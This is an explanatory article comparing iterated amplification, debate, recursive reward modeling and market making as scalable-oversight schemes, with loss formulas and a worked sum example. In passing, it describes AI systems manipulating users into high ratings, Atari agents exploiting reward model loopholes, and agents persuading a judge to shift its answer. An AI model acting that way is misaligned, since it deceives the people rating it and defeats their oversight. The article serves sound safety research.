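# How iterated amplification relates to debate, recursive reward modeling and market making

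## The four training schemes and the problem they share

Iterated amplification, debate, recursive reward modeling and market making are four proposals for training AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot reliably judge without help. Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight. In each proposal, AI models, often including the model being trained, help the person who supplies the training signal. The proposals differ in how the models help and in what the training rewards.

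Three of the four schemes come from 2018 papers. Two of these papers came out of OpenAI: *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, and *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification. The third, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), came from DeepMind and set out recursive reward modeling as a research direction. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed market making in a post, *AI safety via market making* (2020). Shortly before, Hubinger had compared the three older schemes with several others in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), and some of the notation below comes from that comparison.

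### Where human feedback runs out

A machine learning system needs some signal of how well it is doing, and Christiano and colleagues sort tasks by where that signal can come from. In Go, a program can check who won. No program can judge whether a car is driving well, but a person can provide the signal by demonstrating good driving or by rating what the system does. They call a third kind of task "beyond human scale". Examples are setting economic policy, managing the security of a large computer network and designing a city's transit system. One person cannot do these alone or take in enough of the situation to rate another's attempt.

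Waiting for the outcome avoids the difficulty but is slow. In the transit example, each data point takes ten years. The usual alternative is to measure something easier. A company might train a system to raise the satisfaction that users report, because reported satisfaction is easy to collect and tends to go along with real benefit. Strong optimization can raise reported satisfaction without raising real benefit, and the system may learn to keep up false appearances or to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

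Ordinary human feedback has the same weakness. A rater scores how good an answer looks, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This works as long as the rater can tell good answers from bad ones. When the rater cannot, a good answer and a bad one get about the same score, so the scores give training no way to distinguish them. If the bad answer is more convincing, training favors it, and a more capable model can produce more such answers. Harth (2020), in *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, points out that a question-answering system trained on human ratings learns to produce answers that people like, which is a different objective from producing answers that are true and useful.

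Hubinger's overview separates two questions about any training scheme, a distinction used throughout the literature. Outer alignment is the question of whether people would want a model that optimized exactly the given loss or reward. Inner alignment is the question of whether the trained model pursues that objective or something else that happened to score well during training. Human feedback's failure on hard tasks is an outer alignment failure, because it would remain even if training worked perfectly. The four schemes are primarily attempts to repair it.

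Leike and colleagues list several reasons why a judge may have difficulty. The material may be very technical, like machine code, or very complex, like a corporate network or a folded protein. It may have too many dimensions to look at, like the internal activations of a neural network. Its effects may also be delayed, as when someone introduces a new gene into an ecosystem. A cleverer or more patient judge would help with some of these problems but hardly at all with others.

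Irving and colleagues rank tasks by how hard they are for a person to supervise. In the easiest case, the person can demonstrate the task. In the next, the person cannot perform the task but can recognize a good performance; their example is a robot doing a backflip. In harder cases, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice unless someone points it out. That objection may itself have a flaw that someone else has to point out, and so on.

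### Help for the judge

According to Harth, amplification and debate share the idea that an AI system must help its trainers while it is being trained. If the judge needs someone to point out flaws and only an AI system can, then the AI system has to do it. This applies equally to recursive reward modeling and market making. In all four schemes, the judge is the human (or the stand-in for a human) whose decisions supply the training signal.

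Relying on the model's help seems circular, since if the judge cannot check the model's answer, it is not clear why the judge should trust its help. Amplification and recursive reward modeling address this by asking for help only with tasks easier than the one at hand, which earlier training should ideally have made the helper reliable at. In debate and market making, the help comes from a model that earns reward by changing the judge's mind, or a forecast of the judge's view, and it can do this by exposing a mistake. Neither approach guarantees good help. The helper may still get an easier task wrong, and a false argument may change the judge's mind as effectively as a true one.

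The appeal to easier work depends on a hypothesis called factored cognition. Harth informally states it as the claim that each question splits into easier subquestions whose answers together determine the answer to the original. Repeated splitting should end in questions that a smart person can settle in, say, fifteen minutes. If the hypothesis fails at any one jump in difficulty, a scheme that relies on it may stop improving at that level, however well it did at easier levels. The hypothesis has a strong form, in which the human can find the right way to split the question, and a weak form, in which a good split exists and the human can check it once somebody shows it to them.

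### Iterated amplification

Amplification starts with a human H and a model M. Hubinger writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which H answers a question with access to M. Christiano and colleagues call the same procedure Amplify, with a superscript H, and let H consult several copies of the model.

1. The training process draws a question Q.
2. H writes a subquestion, and M answers it. H reads the reply and writes another, up to some fixed number of subquestions, and then composes an answer A to the original Q.
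3. Training adjusts M so that, on seeing Q alone, it produces A.
4. The improved M becomes H's assistant, and the process repeats.

Step 3 is distillation, which compresses a slow system, a person making many calls to a model, into a single fast call. According to Harth, each cycle loses a little competence in distillation and gains some in amplification, so the scheme makes progress only while the gain is larger than the loss.

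At the start, M answers at random, so Amp(M) is about as good as H alone. M first learns to copy the answers H can give without help. H can then use those answers to tackle slightly harder questions, and M learns the new answers in turn. The assisted human stays modestly ahead of the model throughout. Christiano and colleagues point out that the help can be inefficient, since if ten copies working together do 10% better than one copy, the combination still yields a useful signal.

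In the transit example, H might compare two designs by asking which is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. Each question splits further, into questions about particular routes, likely construction costs and maintenance over the years. Combining the answers requires value judgments, such as how much disruption during construction the city should accept for a faster line. No outside measure of a good answer exists, so the standard is implicit in how H splits the question and weighs the answers, and M has to learn it along with the facts.

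Christiano and colleagues reduce the human time needed for training with a second model, H′, which learns to imitate H's choices of subquestions and final answers. H′ then produces most of the training data in H's place. In their experiments, a hand-coded algorithm replaced the human, and the five toy tasks needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to it, compared with tens of millions of examples for ordinary supervised learning on the same tasks. This difference makes sense because splitting a problem is simpler than solving it. But the algorithm already contained the right decomposition, which a person might not find, and Christiano and colleagues accept that the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

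M can learn from the assisted human in two ways. In imitative amplification, H works out an answer and M learns to reproduce it. For a model that outputs text, the loss is the usual one for prediction:

The imitation loss is the average over Q of −log P(A | Q), where A is the answer from Amp(M) and P(A | Q) is the probability M gives to A.

In approval-based amplification, M answers first. H then grades the answer, using M's help to do so:

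Approval loss = −(average over Q of the score that Amp(M) gives to M's own answer).

In both cases, the output of Amp(M) serves as a fixed target for the round, even though M contributed to it. Christiano and colleagues used an averaged version of the recent model as the assistant, because early trials suggested that this made training more stable. Imitation never rewards M for an answer that the assisted human would not have written. Approval can reward such answers, which allows for ideas no human would have had, but also for answers that only look good to the grader.

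Imitation has a cleaner limit. If M copied the assisted human perfectly, training would stop changing it at the point where

M = Amp(M),

that is, where M behaves exactly like H with access to M. Unrolling the equation gives H consulting H, who in turn consults H, and so on without end. Christiano named this tree HCH, a recursive abbreviation of "Humans Consulting HCH". It is an idealization. Hubinger notes that reaching it would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. Harth offers chess as an illustration of the gap: an unlimited tree of people could play perfectly by searching every line of play, and no model that must answer in a moment could do the same. A real M therefore matches the tree only where some quicker method exists for getting the tree's answer. Approval-based amplification does not in general have HCH as its limit, because models that maximize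 approval sit between the humans in its tree.

Once training ends, M answers questions by itself. Christiano and colleagues treat the hierarchy of subquestions as a by-product of training and discard it. They expect M to often reach its answers in a way that looks nothing like that hierarchy.

### Debate

In debate, two AI agents argue in front of a judge. The agents have to find the point that decides the answer, so the judge does not need to split the question into parts. Irving and colleagues define the basic game in five steps.

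1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which agent won.
5. The winner's gain is the loser's loss, and each agent maximizes its own probability of winning.

The last step makes the game zero-sum, so neither agent gains from cooperating. The first agent is trained to increase v, the probability that the judge picks it, and the second is trained to decrease v. The judge follows a written instruction, such as to choose the agent who said the most useful true thing.

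The standard example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge, thinking of the weather, leans towards Bali until Alice points out that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The exchange continues until one side sees no statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows only one path down it. The hope is that, with strong players on both sides, this path is decent evidence about the whole tree, just as one game between two professionals gives an amateur some evidence of who is stronger.

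This only works if the players must stick to one line of argument. In the vacation example, Alice loses if she answers the Bali objection by switching to Hawaii. Harth turns this into two rules for the judge. A debater who changes the subject when challenged loses at once, and whoever is right about the last disputed subquestion wins the entire debate. The rules would be unfair in a debate between people, who often learn something halfway through an argument. Irving and colleagues defend them by arguing that training is supposed to end with two agents who already know their best arguments.

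The two agents are usually copies of one model trained by self-play, the method behind the strongest Go programs. Another model can learn to predict human judges' verdicts and judge most debates in their place. When a question comes with a very large image or a hundred-page document, the judge needs to see only the small parts that matter to the dispute, which the agents reveal. Hubinger's version of debate adds cross-examination of earlier copies of the opponent, along with tools for inspecting the opponent's internal workings.

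After training, the debate is optional. A user can ask a question and take the answer from step 2, trusting it because the model had to be ready to defend whatever it said at that step during training.

Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat this as an empirical question and say the claim may hold in some settings and fail in others. According to Christiano and colleagues, the largest conceptual difference between the two schemes is that amplification has an independent copy of the model answer each subquestion, with no stake in the result, while in debate the replies come from a debater committed to one side of the top-level question.

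### Recursive reward modeling

Amplification and debate, in their basic forms, train a model to answer questions. Leike and colleagues instead start with reward modeling, which trains an agent to act in an environment over many steps. Through reinforcement learning, the agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. In a video game the score provides the reward, but for most useful work nobody can write the reward down, so a second model has to learn it.

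In the plain version, the agent acts and the user gives feedback, for example by saying which of two stretches of behavior was better. A reward model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent trains on the model's rewards. The two learn at the same time so that the user can keep giving feedback, and can notice and correct any loopholes the agent finds in the reward model. In tests on Atari games, agents that trained against a frozen reward model exploited its loopholes, and their apparent score rose while their real score collapsed.

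Because the reward model is separate from the agent, the user does not have to rate every action. This matters because an agent may take weeks of real time to learn a single game. The user also only has to recognize a good result, since reinforcement learning is used to work out which actions caused it. The scheme therefore relies on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the behavior that leads to it.

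For tasks that the user cannot evaluate, Leike and colleagues apply the method to itself. They train a first agent, A₁, on something the user can judge unaided. Each later agent Aₖ gets its feedback from a user who has the previous agent's help:

- the user, assisted by Aₖ₋₁, evaluates what Aₖ does;
- a reward model rₖ learns to predict these evaluations;
- reinforcement learning trains Aₖ to maximize the reward from rₖ.

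Their main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every piece of feedback would take far too long. Instead, assistant agents could summarize the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose, and the user would judge the novel from their reports. Each of these jobs is easier than writing the book, and most educated people could do it, so the user can train the assistants by reward modeling in turn. The same approach would work for a research agent, with other agents checking whether the experiments were sound and whether the paper reports them accurately.

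This scheme divides up the evaluation of the novel but not the novel itself. The parts of the evaluation have to cover everything that matters, because the new agent may do anything with an aspect of the result that nobody checks. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose how to divide the evaluation while another criticizes the proposal for what it leaves out. They leave open whether small mistakes by Aₖ₋₁ grow into larger ones in the training of Aₖ, or whether checks between agents could dampen them. Such mistakes are a greater concern here than in a single round of human feedback, because the user does a smaller share of the evaluation as k grows.

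What goes into use at the end is the latest agent. It acts directly, without consulting the reward model that trained it.

### Market making

Market making, like debate, uses adversarial argument, but it gives the two sides different jobs. One model, M, predicts what the judge will finally believe. An adversary, Adv, earns reward for moving that prediction. *AI safety via market making* describes the following training loop for the simplest case, a yes-or-no question.

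1. M reads the question, together with any arguments so far, and outputs pₜ, the probability that H will end up saying yes.
2. Adv, which can query M, writes an argument meant to shift the prediction.
3. The argument joins the question, and M predicts again, giving pₜ₊₁.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the predictions stop changing, or until a set number of rounds has passed.
5. H reads the question with all the arguments and gives a final probability, p∗.

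M's loss at every step measures the distance between pₜ and p∗. Cross-entropy, a common loss for probabilities, does this job:

Loss of M at step t = −p∗ log pₜ − (1 − p∗) log(1 − pₜ),

which is smallest when pₜ equals p∗. Adv's reward for an argument is the size of the shift that follows it:

Reward of Adv at step t = |pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|.

For the last argument, H's own estimate p∗ can take the place of the next prediction. Every prediction is scored against p∗, including M's first, before any arguments, so M has to learn to anticipate the arguments.

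Suppose M opens at 0.50. Adv finds an argument that raises the prediction to 0.80 and earns 0.30. It then finds a rebuttal that lowers the prediction to 0.35 and earns 0.45. If H, after reading both, also says 0.35, then M has lost a little by opening at 0.50 and more by moving to 0.80 after the first argument. A better-trained M would have opened near 0.35 and stayed there. The same adversary can argue for yes in one round and no in the next, depending on which way it can move the prediction. The rule needs an adversary that maximizes only its reward for the current step (a property called myopia), because one that planned ahead could earn more by releasing its information in small portions.

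The name "market making" comes from prediction markets, where a share might pay one dollar if a statement turns out to be true. Some traders may be able to change how likely the statement is as well as buy shares. If the price is $0.50 and a trader knows how to raise the probability to 0.80, one dollar buys two shares that are then worth $1.60 on average. A trader who could lower the probability would instead profit from shares that pay if the statement is false. Either way, the profit grows with the distance between the old price and the new probability, so a steady price suggests that no available action would change the probability much. In market making, arguments replace the actions and H's opinion replaces the statement, so a steady price is an estimate of what H would think after hearing every argument.

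To handle questions without a yes-or-no answer, M only needs to output a probability distribution over all the answers H might write. After training, M serves as an oracle for H's considered opinion. Hubinger discards Adv because its objective keeps shifting as M incorporates its arguments, and because it is unlikely to be very useful on its own.

Few experiments have tested this scheme. In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) built a version with language models and a numerical stopping rule. The exchange ends after ten predictions, or earlier if the last three lie within 0.2 of one another. They prompt the same language model for both roles, and no human gives a verdict at the end, so their version lacks p∗, the quantity that M is supposed to learn to predict. It can show whether a language model's answer improves under argument, which is a narrower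 question than whether Hubinger's training would work.

### One sum in four settings

A small arithmetic problem makes the schemes easier to compare. It is adapted from a comment on *AI safety via market making*, in which a reader used the sum of a list of numbers to ask how much each scheme can achieve with a weak judge. The 2018 papers contain similar problems. Christiano and colleagues trained a model to sum a function's values by splitting its inputs in half and adding the two results, and Irving and colleagues describe a debate that counts prime numbers by repeatedly halving a range.

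The question is what the numbers in the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6 add up to. The models can see all eight numbers. The judge can look at any two and add them, but can't do any longer calculation. The correct total is 31, but the judge cannot confirm this alone.

In imitative amplification, the judge receives the question and asks M for the sum of the first four numbers and the sum of the last four. If M outputs 9 and 22, the judge adds them to get 31, which becomes M's training target for the whole list. The training questions must also include lists of four and lists of two, because these come up as subquestions. In the approval-based variant, M first outputs a total, and the judge then grades it by asking M for the same two sums.

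In debate, both agents see the list and state a total, say 31 and 33. The judge cannot tell which is right. The agent defending 33 has to give a subtotal for each half of the list, perhaps 11 and 22. The opponent chooses to dispute the 11, so the agent splits it into 4 and 7. The opponent then disputes the 7, and the judge only has to add the two numbers in that part of the list, 4 and 1.

In recursive reward modeling, the agent in training proposes a total for the judge to evaluate. An assistant agent, trained earlier on lists of four, gives the judge the sum of each half of the list. The judge adds the two sums, compares the result with the proposed total and gives feedback. A reward model learns from many such evaluations, and the agent trains on the rewards that model assigns.

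In market making, M receives the question and predicts which total the judge will name at the end. Adv then offers arguments, each of which may mention two numbers and claim what they add up to. After the last argument the judge names a total, and M's loss depends on how well it predicted that total. The rules must also specify whether Adv may cite M's predictions about shorter lists in an argument. The comments under the post are largely about this question, because a judge who accepts such citations can handle far longer lists than one who does not.

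The table sets out the division of labor in each scheme.

| Scheme | Who splits the question | What training changes | What goes into use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | The judge, by choosing subquestions | M, and optionally a model that imitates the judge's choices | M alone |
| Debate | The debaters, by choosing what to assert and what to dispute | One model playing both sides, and optionally a model that predicts verdicts | The model's opening answer |
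| Recursive reward modeling | The judge, who splits the evaluation and hands parts to earlier agents | A reward model and an agent at each level | The latest agent |
| Market making | The adversary, by choosing which arguments to show | M and the adversary | M alone |

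## Recursive reward modeling as a form of amplification

In both recursive reward modeling and iterated amplification, a model helps the judge, and the next model trains on what the judge decides with that help. Leike and colleagues write that their scheme "can be thought of as an instance of *iterated amplification*", with reward modeling in place of supervised or imitation learning. Hubinger, a little more strongly, calls it "effectively a form of amplification" in which reward modeling serves as the distillation step.

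How informative this claim is depends on how broadly "iterated amplification" is defined. Christiano and colleagues leave three choices open: which tasks the model trains on, how the human and the copies of the model work together, and how the model learns from the combination. Their experiments used question answering, delegation of subquestions and supervised learning. But in many important applications, they expect to learn a reward function from the assisted human and then train the model to maximize it. This approach, which they described a month before the DeepMind paper appeared, includes most of recursive reward modeling.

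When Vika (2018) posted *New safety research agenda* on the forum LessWrong to announce the DeepMind paper, Wei Dai asked in a comment whether the work was a subset of Paul Christiano's research program. Christiano, he pointed out, had already written about applying reward modeling recursively. Jan Leike replied that he was not entirely sure. While developing the scheme, his group had understood amplification as something "quite different", in which a model is trained to copy an expert's reasoning step by step. He said that on the broad reading even the Go program AlphaGo was an instance, and it was not obvious to him what wasn't. Christiano answered that he did mean a very general framework, in which one procedure makes an agent more capable, another uses a strong expert to train an efficient agent, and each builds on the other's output. He wrote that recursive reward modeling fits this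 description, although he understood that the DeepMind group had arrived at it mostly independently.

The claim is true under that definition, but so many training methods would qualify that it is not very informative. A more useful question is whether recursive reward modeling can reproduce the narrower, imitative variant of amplification, whose limit is HCH.

### From scores to imitation

In a restricted case, recursive reward modeling can be simplified until only imitative amplification is left. Hubinger showed this in 2020 as one step in a proof about which problems the schemes could in principle answer. A follow-up post, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, reuses the step to reach a stronger bound. Let Q be a question, a the agent's answer, and A the answer that the judge would give with the current model's help.

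1. Every episode has a single step. The agent reads Q and answers a, and the episode ends, so no later reward can influence its choice. The judge, with help, gives the pair a score S(Q, a), and the reward model R learns to predict that score. The agent's loss is −(average over Q of R(Q, a)).
2. Suppose that R learns the scores perfectly. Then S can replace R, and the loss becomes −(average over Q of S(Q, a)). This is the loss of approval-based amplification.
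3. The judge now adopts a particular scoring rule, which is to work out A and score a by its distance from A. In symbols, S(Q, a) = −d(a, A), where d is some measure of distance. The loss becomes the average over Q of d(a, A).
4. This loss reaches its minimum, zero, when a equals A for every question. At that point the model answers exactly as the judge would with the model's help, or M = Amp(M), which is the fixed point of imitative amplification.

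The scoring rule in step 3 requires the judge to compute the distance between the two answers, so both must be short enough to compare. Hubinger also specifies in the overview that A should be what the judge would have answered before seeing a. Otherwise, an agent could improve its score by persuading the judge to move A closer to the agent's own answer.

The match is exact at the optimum, but the two losses can differ elsewhere. If the judge's answer to a question varies, the usual imitation loss trains M to give each answer as often as the judge does, while a distance loss trains M to give the single answer that is closest on average to the judge's answers. Hubinger avoids this complication by assuming that the judge has one definite answer to each question.

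In the eight-number example, a judge who can add only two numbers at a time might evaluate answers for the sum of the first half of the list, 3, 1, 4, 1. An assistant trained on pairs reports that 3 and 1 make 4 and that 4 and 1 make 5. The judge adds the two results, so A is 9. If d is the absolute difference between two numbers, an answer of 7 scores −2, an answer of 12 scores −3, and 9 scores 0. The reward model learns these scores, and an agent that maximizes them answers 9. In imitative amplification, the judge would do the same work with the same assistant and then provide the 9 as a training target.

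Both schemes also pass on mistakes in the same way. If the assistant outputs 5 for 3 + 1, the judge gets 10, and both schemes train the next model to output 10.

The example also shows that the scoring rule is strange to use in practice. A score of −2 for the answer 7 could mean that the right answer is 5 or 9, so the agent has to try again to find out. A judge who has already worked out that the answer is 9 could simply say so. The derivation therefore proves that recursive reward modeling can do what imitative amplification does if the judge chooses to score this way, but it doesn't prove the converse. Most judges would score an answer without first producing their own, and imitative amplification cannot use such a score.

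### What the one-step case leaves out

Leike and colleagues designed their scheme for agents that act over many time steps, a feature that step 1 removes. A novel could perhaps count as one very long answer, but a robot's backflip could not, because each movement depends on where the previous one left the robot. An agent trained on the total reward of an episode may accept a poor position now to reach a better one later.

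With one-step rewards, the judge, rather than the learning algorithm, has to work out how much each action contributes to the outcome. Leike and colleagues discuss two existing methods, TAMER and COACH, which train an agent on human feedback about individual actions. A user could teach a backflip this way without being able to do one, but would have to know which movements lead up to it. Leike and colleagues expect this to limit the agent's ingenuity, and the user also becomes responsible for foreseeing bad long-term consequences. They add that such agents may have less incentive to cause some kinds of harm, since the harm might take several steps to increase reward. Hubinger likewise distinguishes recursive reward modeling from approval-based amplification by its ability to learn long-term strategies that maximizing short-term approval would not encourage. This difference disappears when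 recursive reward modeling uses one-step rewards.

An agent acting in an environment also partly chooses its next situation, whereas the questions in the derivation come from a fixed distribution. The agent may therefore reach states on which nobody has given feedback. The reward model then has to be accurate about states the agent has never visited, which Leike and colleagues list among the problems without a principled solution.

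Step 2 assumes that the reward model makes no errors. Leike and colleagues reproduce a comparison, across nine Atari games, of the reward a model learned from human preferences with the game's true score. The two agreed well in some games, such as Beamrider and Hero, and poorly in others, such as Breakout and Private Eye. Such errors matter more for an agent that maximizes reward than for one that imitates. Suppose the reward model has learned the right scores for every answer up to 20 but mistakenly gives 50 a score of +1. An agent that searches for the highest score will answer 50, however rare the mistake is. A model trained to predict the judge's answer also makes errors, but nothing in its training steers it towards them. Leike and colleagues say that whether better reward models can prevent such exploitation in practice is "arguably one of the biggest open questions" about their approach.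 Even with a correct reward model, the agent might explore too little, or stop improving too early, to find the behavior with the highest reward.

The last omission concerns the helpers. In imitative amplification, one model answers both the main question and the subquestions. In recursive reward modeling, Leike and colleagues note, helping to evaluate Aₖ's work is a different task from the one Aₖ performs. For instance, the assistants that help evaluate a novel-writing agent's work never need to write a shorter novel. Hubinger derives amplification from this arrangement by treating all the agents as one model at successive stages of training. Leike and colleagues allow this version, since the agents can share parameters or be copies of a single agent, but they also allow entirely separate models.

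This difference is smaller than it looks, because subquestions in amplification can also differ in kind from the main question. Deciding whether a city should build a transit line is a very different task from estimating what similar lines cost to maintain, and a general model would have to learn both. Christiano and colleagues require the designer to ensure that the training questions cover every subquestion the human might ask. In recursive reward modeling, the designer must similarly choose a sequence of evaluation tasks, each simpler and narrower than the task it helps evaluate.

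### Judging without producing

The scoring rule in step 3 also makes no use of recursive reward modeling's main assumption, that judging a result is often easier than producing it. For Leike and colleagues, "easier" can mean that evaluation takes less labor or fewer insights, or that it is less difficult in the formal sense used in complexity theory. A judge who scores by distance has to produce the correct answer first. This hardly matters for a sum, but to grade an agent's novel, the judge and the assistants would have to write their own novel.

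Leike and colleagues support the assumption partly by pointing out that reviewers routinely assess research papers they could not have written. They also use a standard example from computer science. Finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, but anyone can quickly check a proposed trip by following it. Most computer scientists believe that many problems have this asymmetry, though nobody has proved it. But checking a trip is quick because the rule for a valid trip is explicit, and no such rule exists for a good novel or a good transit system.

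Leike and colleagues point out that the assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing it fails for some tasks. To judge whether "yes" is the right answer to a yes-or-no question, one has to answer the question. They propose asking for an explanation as well, since checking an explanation is usually easier than finding one. The same applies to the eight-number sum. The judge can check a bare total of 31 only by adding up the list. If the agent also has to show its subtotals, the judge can easily confirm that 9 and 22 make 31, which leaves two smaller claims to check. Asking for an explanation helps only if the judge can follow it, alone or with help.

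Some evidence suggests that models can help with this. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike cites an experiment in which a model's critiques helped people find 50% more flaws than they would have found alone, and says the result made him much more optimistic about recursive reward modeling. He describes the task as not hard for humans, so the experiment is better evidence that assistance improves people's evaluations than that it is enough for tasks they could not judge at all without it.

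For harder tasks, the scheme needs a second assumption, that evaluation can be split into easier parts. This is a form of factored cognition that applies only to the judging. In the 2018 discussion under Vika's post, a reader asked how the scheme would handle the question "what is 1+2+3+4?", supposing that one agent would split it into 1+2 and 3+4. Leike replied that this described imitation of an expert's reasoning, and that in recursive reward modeling "decomposition only happens on the evaluation". In his example, one agent proposes a plan and another looks for its largest weakness, which helps the human grade the plan but isn't a part from which to build a better one. The human judges the plan by deciding whether the weakness is real and how serious it is.

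Splitting an evaluation may well be easier than splitting the work. Ten people could each report on one aspect of a finished novel, but they probably couldn't produce a coherent one by writing two chapters each without consulting one another. However, a judge who sees only the separate reports could miss qualities of the whole book, such as whether the ending follows from what came before.

Amplification can also split evaluations into parts. In the transit example from Christiano and colleagues, the answer to the question is an evaluation, so the judge would do the same work in either scheme. Recursive reward modeling even includes an imitative step, since the reward model learns by predicting what the assisted judge will say. The schemes differ at the next step, when recursive reward modeling trains another model to find whatever the reward model scores highest.

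The two safety arguments also have the same form. Leike and colleagues compare theirs to mathematical induction: if each round of reward modeling yields an aligned agent and the errors stay bounded from one round to the next, then every agent in the sequence is aligned. In the discussion under Vika's post, Christiano's hopes for amplification depend on a similar pair of conditions, that the human-plus-model system stays aligned and that distillation preserves this, provided the expert is "smart enough" compared with the agent it trains. Recursive reward modeling depends more on the distillation condition, because the assisted judge only has to recognize a result better than anyone could have demonstrated. As in approval-based amplification, the agent can therefore make discoveries like AlphaGo's Move 37, but it can also produce results that merely look good.

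Leike and colleagues see a trade-off between imitating expert reasoning and recursive reward modeling. They expect imitation to produce agents that people can interpret and trust more easily. They think whether it could compete economically depends on how good the expert's reasoning is and on whether the task is easier to evaluate than to perform.

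## Turning amplification into debate, and debate into market making

Approval-based amplification is also close to debate. Paul Christiano described the connection in an online comment about the debate proposal, starting from a version of amplification that uses reinforcement learning. Further changes turn debate into market making. Both links are looser than the link between recursive reward modeling and imitative amplification, because each step changes what the training rewards. The only exact match among these schemes is between imitative amplification and one setting of a hybrid scheme by Hubinger.

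### From two sampled answers to two debaters

Christiano's version of amplification works as follows.

1. The model samples two answers to a question.
2. The human decides which answer is better, and asks the model subquestions in order to decide.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce answers that the human marks as better.

This already looks a lot like debate, since two candidate answers compete and a human picks one. But in amplification, the model is rewarded for giving the subanswer that would win a comparison about that subquestion alone, whereas in debate, subanswers come from someone with a stake in the main question.

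In the eight-number example, suppose the two sampled answers are 31 and 33, and the judge asks for the sum of the first four numbers. In amplification, the model should answer 9, because 9 would beat any other answer if the question were asked by itself. The reward doesn't depend on whether 9 supports 31 or 33. But because the second half of the list adds up to 22, a debater defending 33 must either claim 11 for the first half or admit the 9 and claim 24 for the second.

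For the scheme to become debate, every subanswer must belong to one side and be rewarded according to the final verdict. The learning algorithm must also treat the whole exchange as a single episode, so that an early statement can earn credit for what happens later. Christiano regards who chooses the subquestions as incidental, since a judge can always ask the model which one to ask next.

The result resembles amplification but isn't equivalent to it. If the model answered every subquestion truthfully in both schemes, the judge could reach the same verdict. But in amplification, the reason to trust a subanswer is the model's earlier training on easier questions, while in debate it is the presence of an opponent.

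Christiano starts from reinforcement learning because he doubts that a model could copy the assisted human well enough. Imitating an expert exactly is generally harder than doing the expert's task, and an approximate copy may lose whatever made the original succeed. If a model roughly reproduces the movements a robot uses to pick up a glass, there is no particular reason to expect the robot to end up holding it. The only reason he sees to avoid reinforcement learning is that the judge may know too little about an answer to reward it properly, and he thinks researchers have to solve that problem anyway.

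### Errors buried deep in the tree

Christiano's main argument for debate, which he dates to 2015, is that it can direct training to the subquestions where the model makes errors. Amplification can generate a vast tree of questions, but training covers only part of it, so an error deep in the tree may never be corrected. In debate, a debater who knows of an error in the opponent's case has a reason to steer the argument towards it.

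Suppose, for example, that each question splits into three subquestions, and that this continues for six levels. The bottom level then holds 3⁶ = 729 questions, and the model gets exactly one of them wrong. If training follows a single path from top to bottom and picks a branch at random each time, it reaches the error with probability 1/729, or about 0.14%. Training needs about 505 such paths to have an even chance of finding the error. A debater who knows where the error is can reach it in six choices. With twelve levels, the bottom holds 531,441 questions and the debater needs twelve choices.

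The advantage shrinks if the debater is unsure where to look. A debater who picks the right branch nine times out of ten reaches the error in 53% of debates. One who picks it two times out of three reaches it in about 9%, which is still 64 times better than chance. A debater with no idea where the error is does no better than random sampling.

The example also makes amplification look somewhat worse than it is. A model that learns to add two numbers on one branch will probably add them correctly on others, so training can correct an error without sampling the branch that contains it. The sampling also doesn't have to be random. In the comments under *AI safety via market making*, one suggestion for the same difficulty is to train on subquestions some fraction of the time, choosing them by an estimate of how useful each would be. A designer would still need a way to produce that estimate,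 whereas in debate the opponent has an incentive to find the useful subquestion in order to win.

### From two debaters to a predictor and an adversary

Debate gives both sides the same job, but Christiano's earlier proposal, *Adversarial collaboration*, gives them different ones. It describes an employer whose staff are much smarter than the employer. Team A proposes a plan that the employer should find good, and team B tries to convince the employer that it isn't. Ideally, team B knows everything that team A knows and has longer to think. Because a clever critic can find fault with almost any plan, Christiano requires team B to find significant flaws. If team B claims that the problems are serious but too subtle to explain, the employer can call a tie, in which case team B earns nothing and the plan isn't used.

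Market making again gives the models unequal roles, although M, unlike team A, gains nothing by convincing anyone. The link to debate is a model that predicts the judge's verdicts, which debate may use so that the judge doesn't have to decide every round. In market making, this predictor is M, the model that training is meant to produce.

One adversary then replaces both debaters, and it has no answer of its own to defend.

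This freedom has a drawback. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, points out in a comment under *AI safety via market making* that a debate judge only has to identify the better of two arguments, whereas a market making judge has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments shown. In the eight-number example, the debate judge can decide the debate by adding 4 and 1, because the defender of 33 has committed to an answer for that sum and loses if it is wrong. The adversary in market making has made no such commitment, so the judge has no reason to believe a subtotal that the adversary only asserts. The adversary would have to show all seven additions that lead to 31.

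Letting the adversary cite M's predictions about shorter lists removes this burden. H would take the sums of the two halves from M and add them, and their total would become the target for M's prediction about the whole list. This is very nearly imitative amplification, except that an adversary chooses the subquestions instead of H.

### How far the market analogy goes

The comparison with prediction markets was what first led Hubinger to the scheme, and writing out the trader's profit shows how close the match is. Let p be the price of a "yes" share, q the probability after the trader has acted to change it, and b the trader's budget, which is too small to move the price. If q is higher than p, the trader buys b/p shares in "yes", and the expected profit is

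b(q − p)/p.

If q is lower than p, the trader buys b/(1 − p) shares in "no", and the expected profit is

b(p − q)/(1 − p).

The trader's profit only approximately matches the adversary's reward, which is the distance between the two values, because profit per dollar spent depends on whether the trader raises or lowers the probability. At a price of 0.80, a trader who raises the probability to 1.00 makes 25 cents for each dollar spent, while one who lowers it to 0.60 makes a dollar. Market making gives the adversary 0.20 in both cases.

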